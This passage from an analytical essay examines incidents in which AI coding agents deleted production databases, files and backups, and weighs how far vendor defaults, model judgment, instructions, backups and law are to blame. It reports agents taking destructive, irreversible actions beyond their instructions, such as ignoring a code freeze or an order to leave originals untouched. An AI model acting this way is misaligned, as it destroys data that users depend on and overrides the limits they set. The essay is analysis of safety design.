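Madden's post also shows that it can be hard to separate causing a mistake from making it worse. Earlier versions of Prisma suggested a full reset whenever they couldn't handle the state of the database. When a warning stopped an unattended run, the error message included the option that would bypass it. Madden says an agent that needed to change one field dropped 87 tables this way, because its settings file pointed at production. The tool's standard behaviour probably made the mistake both more likely and more damaging.

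### The 48,218 files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, but TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes it, and InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives more detail.

The developer was repairing software that analyses past prices of stock options. He had told the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test its repairs on the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that point to folders elsewhere. While clearing out the old copy, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they pointed to. It deleted about 55,550 files in total, but should have deleted only about 7,300.

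The project used Git, but the agent also deleted the part of the repository that held the files' contents. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files. A repository on the same disk as the project can be deleted along with it, like a snapshot stored with its original. Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote copy, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

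### The television series

On 14 October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition that the Swedish broadcaster TV4 had planned to launch on 22 November. According to the newspaper, the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" the same day but said it didn't know of any AI involvement (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

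*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved. Its programme director said a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the series again, but TV4 had to move the launch to 2027. TV4 hasn't published the investigation, so some doubt remains, but a named executive and an inquiry are better evidence than anonymous sources.

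The case is still a useful comparison. If TV4 is right, a person made the kind of mistake people fear from agents, and the loss was just as large because the backup didn't work.

### Seven incidents side by side

| Incident | What the credential or program could reach | Default or choice? | Could the customer undo it? | What survived | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The whole Railway account | In effect a default | No | A three-month-old copy, plus newer data only Railway could restore | About 2 days |
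| DataTalks.Club | Production systems on AWS | Customer's choice | No | A snapshot only AWS could restore | About 24 hours |
| Replit | Development and production data | Default | Yes, by hand | Recoverable data on the platform | Unreported |
| Cost Explorer | A production environment in one region | Disputed | Unreported | Unreported | 13 hours |
| Supabase | The production database | Customer's choice | No | Partial backups and other sources | Unreported |
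| 48,218 files | The developer's live files | Default | Apparently not | File names in Git, without the contents | Unreported |
| Television series | The server with the finished edit | Unknown | No | Raw footage | Launch delayed to 2027 |

Bad defaults don't fully explain the damage, as the third column shows. Two customers deliberately gave an agent access to production. At DataTalks.Club, though, access was only part of the problem, because Terraform's default then also removed the automated backups.

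The next table lists the one change to a default that would probably have reduced each loss the most, assuming the agent made the same mistake and the customer kept the new default.

| Incident | Changed default | Likely effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A 48-hour undo for deletions through the API | Recent data back within the hour | High |
| DataTalks.Club | Terraform keeps automated backups | Owner restores the database himself | High |
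| Replit | Separate development and production databases | No live data lost | High |
| Supabase | Prisma refuses to empty a database that holds data | That command does no harm | High |
| Cost Explorer | A second person must approve production changes | Deletion stopped in advance | Moderate |
| 48,218 files | Deleted files go to a recycle bin | Most files recoverable | Low to moderate |
| Television series | Unknown | Unknown | None |

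In the PocketOS case, Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window to undo it would have been long enough. A token with narrower permissions is less certain to have helped, because the original token was created to manage production web addresses.

In the DataTalks.Club incident, Grigorev could have started restoring the database that night, instead of waiting for AWS, if the automated backups had been intact. His nightly test now restores a backup in 20 to 30 minutes, though after the incident he would still have had to rebuild the network and servers. Deletion protection might have saved the database without any restore, but only if the agent had stopped when AWS refused the deletion request.

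**Cost Explorer.** A second engineer might have noticed that the agent was about to delete a production environment. But approvers sometimes miss things, as Anthropic's study of permission prompts found, and the published accounts don't include what the approver would have seen.

Files deleted in Windows' File Explorer normally go to the Recycle Bin, but the usual command-line tools delete files immediately. Railway's dashboard and its old API differed in much the same way. A recycle bin for commands would probably have saved most of the 48,218 files if it had enough room and the agent didn't empty it. Claude Code's sandbox, which is off by default, might have prevented the deletion entirely if it worked on the developer's computer and the live files were outside the folders the agent could change, but neither is clear from the published accounts.

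Other ways of recovering the files might also have failed. In the forum thread *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a Cursor employee warned a customer in a similar position that recovery tools seldom work on solid-state drives. These drives clear the space that deleted files occupied, whereas older hard disks often leave the contents in place until something overwrites them.

Even where it is fairly certain how much damage a different default would have prevented, that doesn't give a percentage of the damage "due to" defaults. At PocketOS, an undo window would have saved nearly everything. A complete offsite copy from that morning would have saved almost as much, and so would a token that worked only in staging, if the agent had found no other. Each of the three missing safeguards could therefore be blamed for about 100% of the loss, which adds up to 300%. It makes more sense to ask how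 much one particular change would have saved.

### A controlled test of one setting

The replication of the Replit incident by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing the claim, because only the database behind the project's tests differed. Agents wiped production records in about half of the sessions without a temporary database and in none of the 15 sessions with one. With so few sessions, the true rate under the safer setting could still be as high as about 22%, but the temporary database held no live records, so there is good reason to expect a rate close to zero. The experiment covers one setting and one kind of task, so narrower tokens or longer undo periods might not reduce losses by the same proportion.

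### Which failures become public

The seven incidents are a poor sample of what agents do, because reporters and angry customers write about large losses. If an agent deletes a volume and the owner restores it five minutes later, the incident will probably go unreported, so cases where good defaults worked are mostly missing.

Counting how often permissive defaults appear in incident accounts wouldn't help much. If nine in ten customers have permissive settings, about nine in ten incidents would involve those settings even if they made no difference. Tracing what a deletion removed and what could have stopped it provides better evidence.

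The cases also don't include a count of runs in which nothing went wrong. The developer who lost 48,218 files did report ten successful jobs before the failure, but these are weak evidence that the agent was reliable. An agent that fails on 26% of jobs still has about a one in twenty chance of completing ten in a row. The successes do help explain why someone might stop worrying about an agent's access.

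Several articles can also rest on a single account. InternetUA and SC Media UK both drew on TechRadar for the 48,218 files, and TechRadar relied on the developer's post. The AI Incident Database lists three reports of the Supabase case, but one is the developer's post and the other two are write-ups on websites. One of the write-ups dates the deletion to early August, although Antipov published his article on 30 July.

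Incident databases can also introduce errors. According to the description in the OECD's entry on DataTalks.Club, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, which is marked as AI-generated, Grigorev lost two and a half years of data. The description omits that AWS restored it. Anyone who used such entries to estimate the damage from agents would count a one-day outage as a permanent loss.

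Journalists may prefer the version of events that involves an AI agent. On the day the television story broke, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) treated the AI claim as disputed. A day later, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) attributed the claim to unnamed sources. But *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) states that an AI agent deleted the season, even though its subheading gives TV4's explanation of human error and a failed backup.

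After an agent failure, a customer who skipped backups may prefer to blame the agent, while a vendor that sells agents may prefer to blame the customer's settings. The Cost Explorer case is unusual because Amazon, which blamed the permissions, both sells the agent and runs the platform.

### The model's judgment

The most obvious alternative to blaming defaults is that the models weren't good enough, since a more careful model would have avoided all the mistakes that agents made in these incidents. GPT-5.6-luna's 60 harmless sessions in the Replit replication suggest that model choice does affect how often things go wrong.

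One bad model doesn't necessarily explain the losses. In the forum post *Critical Bug Report*, a customer describes losing an entire Supabase database while using Gemini 3.1 Pro in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The agent said it had accidentally deleted all the tables while trying to reset an administrator's password. That explanation is as unreliable as any other agent's account of itself, but the loss resembles the one with Claude Opus 5, a model from a different company.

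Customers also don't always control which model does the work, so someone who chose a model for its good judgment could end up relying on a different one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, an automatic safety measure had switched the developer's session to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which may have contributed to the deletion.

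Better judgment by agents also wouldn't prevent mistakes made by people. The Railway customer antjanlaban deleted the wrong volume, apparently without an agent, and TV4 says a person caused the loss of its series. An undo window would help in these cases too, as long as the platform applied it to every deletion.

### The operator's instructions

In the cases where the instructions are known, poor instructions explain surprisingly little of the damage, because the agents had been given limits and did the damage anyway. The developer with the 48,218 files had told the agent to leave the originals alone. Lemkin had declared a freeze at Replit, PocketOS had written safety rules, and Grigorev had asked for only the duplicates to be removed.

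The selection of cases also affects how we judge instructions. If clear instructions prevent 99 accidents in 100, only the hundredth appears in the news, and it looks as though instructions never work. Wang and colleagues found that repeating a rule reduced harm, but only modestly in the cases their models tended to fail.

Some of these mistakes would have been hard to forbid in advance. The agent that followed the junctions may well have been trying to obey, since it was clearing out what appeared to be a test copy. An instruction not to touch the originals helps only if the agent can tell which files are the originals. A limit on which folders the agent can change doesn't depend on its ability to tell them apart.

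The Supabase developer, by contrast, let the agent run commands and repair the database on its own. A stricter instruction might have helped, but the agent seems to have acted as if it were naming a disposable database, so an order to protect production might not have changed its command.

### Missing backups

Missing backups are the strongest rival explanation, because a good independent copy reduces the loss whatever the agent and the platform do. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user lost files to the coding agent Codex that were outside the project it was moving, then restored them from a network drive and a program that keeps copies on several devices. In *Cursor Deleted my D Drive*, a thread on Cursor's forum, another user lost files to Cursor's agent six weeks after the last manual backup. Git held most of the project files, but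 the user expected to lose much of their other recent work.

Both customers' agents deleted far too much, and the difference in their losses came largely from the customers' own habits. This is evidence against blaming all the damage on vendors' settings.

On a cloud platform, however, the customer's habits and the platform's defaults are harder to separate. A customer who does nothing gets whatever backups the platform makes by default. On Railway's volumes that means none, and on Amazon RDS it means automated backups that are deleted with the database. Grigorev had nightly backups and reasonably believed they protected him, so blaming him for having no backup would overlook the default that deleted them.

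The television case supports the backup explanation better than any of the agent incidents does. Someone had set up a backup, but it failed. Switching backups on by default wouldn't have prevented the failure, but a routine test restore might have exposed the fault while the edit still existed.

### When the customer had overridden a safe setting

A safer default can't help a customer who has turned it off. On 7 March 2026, another Codex user on Windows found that files had vanished from the project, the desktop and several other folders. The report, reposted as *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), lists the mode as "Full Access". By default, Codex confines an agent's changes to the project and temporary folders. This would probably have protected the files outside the project, but it might not have protected the project itself, which the agent is allowed to edit.

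The user says the deletion came without any command or warning. The post therefore doesn't show what the agent was trying to do, but it suggests that the user's choice of mode made a wider loss possible.

The Cursor customer may also have turned off permission prompts. After the agent deleted the D drive, a Cursor employee advised the customer to turn off the mode that runs terminal commands automatically, so that the agent would ask first. Grigorev had also chosen to skip permission prompts. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, so someone may have turned off that setting before the Cost Explorer incident too.

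Someone in the OpenAI forum thread argued that a warning lets the vendor say "we told you" but "does not make the design safe". The objection has some force when an agent can destroy hundreds of gigabytes after one change of mode. A vendor could let users skip prompts and still keep deleted files for a few days.

People are especially likely to turn off prompts because prompts interrupt them, and a better prompt doesn't protect the many Claude Code users who bypass them. An undo window doesn't slow anyone down until something goes wrong, which gives customers less reason to switch it off. Grigorev skipped the prompts to save time, but he had no similar reason to want his backups deleted with the database.

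## Who is responsible for a default, the platform or its customer?

Cloud contracts divide security between the provider and the customer under the "shared-responsibility model". AWS calls its own share "security of the cloud" and the customer's share "security in the cloud". The provider protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs the service. The customer decides who has access, how to configure each service and what to back up.

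The division of responsibility depends on the type of service. If the tea shop rents a bare virtual machine and installs a database on it, the owner has to keep that database up to date. With a managed database such as Amazon RDS, AWS does most of the updating. In both cases, the owner is responsible for the database's permissions and for keeping a copy that would survive its deletion.

The shared responsibility model works well where only one side can act. For example, only AWS can repair its disks, and only the customer can know that a former employee still has a password. Responsibility for defaults is harder to assign because both sides contribute to them. AWS chose to keep backups for one day by default when a program creates a database through the API, but the setting is part of the customer's configuration. The model is usually read as making the customer responsible for that setting,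 even though AWS chose the value and the customer may not know it exists.

AWS's advice on agents has the same problem. AWS lists giving agents broad policies "for convenience" as a common mistake, and it rates the risk of ignoring its advice as high. It gives customers eight steps to follow, including a quarterly review of unused permissions. The advice is sound, but AWS's own starter toolkit created broad policies for customers who had never asked for them, and the shared-responsibility model made customers responsible for narrowing them.

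Sometimes the platform and its customer each expect the other to add the safeguards. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe two commercial agent products that their team at IBM Research tested in 2025. One was a platform for building agents. It had few restrictions because its developers assumed that users would add their own before going into production, yet users could publish an agent straight from the platform. The other was an assistant that fixes bugs when a user tags a report. Its developers said that a user who applies the tag is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". That seems too broad a reading of consent, because the user can't know in advance what the agent will do.

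### Four parties and one warning

At least four parties could have prevented the PocketOS loss: Crane, Railway, Cursor and Anthropic. Railway warned in its documentation, but not in the API, that wiping a volume deletes its backups. How much that warning matters depends on which party's responsibility is being judged.

There is a case for holding the customer responsible. Crane chose the tools and kept a powerful token in a file where an agent could find it. He was also the only one of the four who knew how important the volume was, since a platform can't distinguish a company's bookings from leftover test data. It is reasonable to expect a business that depends on one database to read a page about backups. The warning strengthens this argument, though it was useful only to someone prepared to export copies, and it didn't cover what Crane's token could delete.

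The argument for holding the platform responsible is that only Railway could change the default for everyone. Suppose a platform has 100,000 customers and each needs 15 minutes to find and understand a warning. Together they would need 25,000 hours, and many would never read it. If the platform's engineers can add an undo window in 500 hours, they can remove the danger with one-fiftieth of the effort. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party in this position the "cheapest cost avoider" and argued that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on that party. On this view, the warning counts against Railway because it shows that the company knew what its design would do.

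The same reasoning leaves some responsibility with the customer. Railway is best placed to add an undo window, but Crane was the person who could most easily have deleted a token he no longer needed.

Cursor, the agent's maker, had promised guardrails and human approval, according to Crane, and customers should be able to rely on what a vendor advertises. Cursor's software also sat between the model and Railway. A rule to ask before any deletion works even if Cursor doesn't know how each hosting company handles backups. But nobody has said publicly whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask.

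**The model's developer**, Anthropic, influenced through training whether the model would check or guess, and that training affects every product built on the model. Wang and colleagues found in experiments that models differ in this respect. Missing a warning in the documentation is also less excusable for a model than for a person, because nobody can read every cloud provider's manuals, but an agent can often look up the relevant page in seconds before it deletes something. However, Anthropic didn't give the agent Railway's token.

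A customer can be careless and a default can still be bad, although much of the argument over blame treats these positions as incompatible. The warning is a fair reason to hold Crane partly responsible for having no newer copy, but it doesn't justify Railway keeping a default that puts everyone who misses the warning at risk.

### How published guidance divides the work

The *2026 Singapore Consensus*, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is unusually specific about who should do what. Its companion volume on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles and divides responsibility for least privilege among three groups.

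| Group | Main duties under least privilege |
|---|---|
| Agent developers | Limit permissions to the current task and check access to tools before each use |
| Deployers, who put agents to work | Fit those limits to their own setting, require fresh approval for anything outside them, and avoid giving agents too much access to the host machine |
| Cloud platforms | Provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and the network |

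Whoever controls the product should enforce isolation. If the developer of the agent or the model sells the finished product, that developer is responsible. Otherwise, the deployer and the cloud platform share the responsibility. Anthropic itself sells Claude Code, so by this standard it should enforce isolation there, but the operating-system sandbox is off by default.

The platform's share leaves a large gap because it concerns the place where an agent runs, and an agent can run elsewhere and still reach a platform through its API, as PocketOS's agent did. A platform could provide excellent isolation and still issue account-wide tokens to anyone who doesn't choose a scope. Bengio and colleagues partly fill this gap under other principles. They recommend a way to roll back consequential actions, and they ask cloud platforms to provide trusted environments that credentials can be tied to,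 so that a stolen credential won't work elsewhere. Tying PocketOS's token to the program that managed its domains might have made it useless to the agent.

Governments also disagree about whether to address developers or deployers. According to Bengio and colleagues, Singapore's media regulator asks developers to limit an agent's tools, while China's industry ministry tells deployers to enforce least privilege and not to let agents use administrator privileges. Huawei Cloud warns deployers of the assistant OpenClaw "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time". This is good advice, but whoever designs a one-click option for granting permissions can also remove it.

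OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, published one for AI agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes misuse of tools and abuse of identity and privileges among its ten risks. It also comes with a principle called "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege. For example, the tea shop's agent might have permission to delete staging disks but still have to ask before each deletion.

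Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the Replit deletion as their example of "Rogue Agents", a category they associate with misalignment and concealment, which puts the fault in the agent. The incident would fit just as well under a category about privileges, since the agent had access to live data. The label matters because a company worried about rogue agents may look for a better model when it needs a separate database.

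Six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on 1 May 2026, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), is the most cautious of the three documents. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. PocketOS's staging job would probably have passed as low-risk, but the stray token made it dangerous.

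The six agencies use "secure by default" mainly to mean that an agent should stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. This helps only if the agent recognises its uncertainty, and PocketOS's agent seems to have acted on a guess. Their stronger advice is that a person should approve actions such as the "deletion of critical records", and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also want organisations to settle legal accountability in advance, but they don't propose how to divide it. They write for developers, vendors and operators of agents, and include no separate section for the platforms whose APIs those agents call.

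All three documents are voluntary. Least privilege for agents is "not yet an enforceable regulation", in the words of Bengio and colleagues.

### What the law requires

The closest thing to a legal duty is in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers hardware and software products sold in the EU. Products must "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration", according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*. A manufacturer can agree otherwise with a business customer only for a tailor-made product. The duty applies from 11 December 2027, and products already on the market by then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Breaking it can cost up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

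The Cyber Resilience Act covers only some cloud services. The European Commission published non-binding guidance on this in July 2026, according to its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. According to the summary of the test in Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a cloud component counts as part of a product if it processes data remotely, the product would lose one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer developed the software or had it developed under its responsibility.

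Suppose the tea shop starts selling a kettle that customers control from their phones, and runs the kettle's software on a rented platform. The shop is now a manufacturer, and its cloud software counts as part of the kettle. The platform's general storage service normally doesn't count, because the shop didn't develop it. If the platform deletes backups along with a volume by default, the shop has to assess that risk as part of its own product, while the platform may have no duty under the Act to change the default. The law here puts responsibility on the platform's customer, much as the shared-responsibility model does.

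Cloud platforms sold as services mostly fall under another EU law, the NIS2 directive, which covers medium-sized and large cloud providers. It requires them to manage risks to their own networks and systems, including through backups, which is different from requiring them to give each customer safe default settings.

Coding agents are more likely to be covered by the Act. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026) notes that the Commission includes standalone software that people download and install. The Act may therefore apply to the default permissions of an agent like Cursor's before it applies to the default scope of a Railway token. A platform's downloadable command-line tool is a harder case. The European Union gives the example of a mobile app that needs its manufacturer's API, and treats the service behind that API as part of the product.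 A command-line tool could arguably bring the platform's API within the Act in the same way. But the same text assigns cloud platforms to NIS2. No court has had to decide the question because the Act's main duties don't apply yet.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that a manufacturer's internal systems, including its deployment pipelines, don't count as remote processing.

It is also unclear whether "secure" covers accidents. Manufacturers interpret the requirement using their own assessment of cybersecurity risks, and a platform might argue that an API is secure if it accepts commands only from authenticated customers. But according to Schutzwerk, the Commission says a manufacturer can't use a vague disclaimer to pass an unsolved design problem to the customer, and a note to "operate in trusted networks only" doesn't replace a login. Cost and commercial strategy aren't sufficient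 excuses on their own either. If regulators treated backups the same way, a platform couldn't shift responsibility to its customers with a sentence in the documentation.

The United States and the United Kingdom rely on voluntary programmes for business software. CISA's 2023 Secure by Design guidance asks software makers to "take ownership of customer security outcomes". It also proposes replacing "hardening guides", which tell customers how to make a product safe, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of relaxing a safe default. In 2024, CISA added a pledge, and AWS, Google and Microsoft were among the first to sign it. Its seven goals include fewer default passwords and wider use of multi-factor login, but not tokens with narrower permissions or backups that survive a deletion. The joint guidance of May 2026 still directs readers to the programme.

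The UK government published its Software Security Code of Practice in May 2025 for companies that sell software to organisations. One of its 14 principles is to follow "secure by design and secure by default principles" throughout development.

| Measure | Who has to comply | From when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of hardware and software products | 11 December 2027 for secure defaults | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
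| EU NIS2 directive | Medium-sized and large cloud providers, for their own risk management | October 2024, through national laws | Fines under national laws |
| US Secure by Design | Nobody, though companies can sign the pledge | Guidance 2023, pledge 2024 | None |
| UK Software Security Code | Nobody, though vendors can adopt it | May 2025 | None |

### What would change vendors' behaviour

Documentation warnings are the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. AWS added one after Unit 42 reported its toolkit's broad roles, but anyone who doesn't read a warning still gets the same default. A warning can also reduce the pressure on a vendor to change the default, because the vendor can point to the warning after a loss. A warning in the API's reply would at least reach the agent.

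Contract terms could do more for customers with bargaining power. A government or a bank can refuse to buy a service unless deleted data stays recoverable for a month. The tea shop has to accept the standard terms, which commonly make customers responsible for backups and limit the provider's liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. If the shop pays $20 a month, that limit is about $240, while losing 3,840 orders worth $20 each would cost it $76,800 in sales. Large buyers might also get the safer setting only for themselves, which wouldn't help the customers who know least about defaults.

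Liability would directly change the vendor's calculation. Suppose a platform has 100,000 customers who each pay $240 a year. A bad default causes 20 of them to lose their data each year, at an average cost of $50,000 per customer, and a safer default would cost the platform $200,000 a year.

- The customers lose $1,000,000 a year in total.
- If all 20 leave, the platform loses $4,800 in annual fees.
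- If it also has to refund each of them a year's fees, it loses another $4,800.
- If it has to pay for a fifth of the customers' losses, it pays $200,000, as much as the safer default would cost.

Bad publicity adds to the platform's costs. On these figures, a capped refund would hardly matter, but liability for much more than a fifth of the losses would make the safer default cheaper for the platform.

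There are serious objections to making platforms liable. Customers who expect compensation may take less care with their own backups. A small platform might not survive one large claim, which could leave the big providers with less competition. Courts would also have to divide losses like the one at PocketOS, where any one of several safeguards would have prevented the loss and different parties could have provided them.

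The EU's new directive on defective products lets individuals, but not businesses, claim compensation for destroyed data, unless they use the data professionally. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product even when people use it through the cloud. Someone who lost family photographs might have a case, but PocketOS and the car rental companies would not.

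Mandatory defaults would protect customers without requiring them to sue or negotiate. The UK already has one for consumer devices. Since April 2024, it has banned manufacturers of connected products such as cameras and smart speakers from shipping them with a universal default password. Violators risk fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. The rule is simple, and an inspector can check compliance by examining the product.

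A minimum undo period for deleted volumes would be almost as easy to check. A rule that tokens must have "appropriate" permissions would be much harder to check, because the right permissions depend on the task. Requiring the narrowest possible token might also frustrate customers into granting full access. Even an undo period would need exceptions for temporary test data and for personal data that a company must erase promptly. If the law set a minimum of 48 hours, vendors might also offer only that, even when their customers need a week.

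Legislation is also slow. The EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024, more than three years before its main duties apply. Railway introduced its 48-hour delay within about a week of the PocketOS deletion, with no law requiring it. That speed is a reason to leave vendors unregulated only if customers can accept that one of them has to lose a database before the vendor acts.
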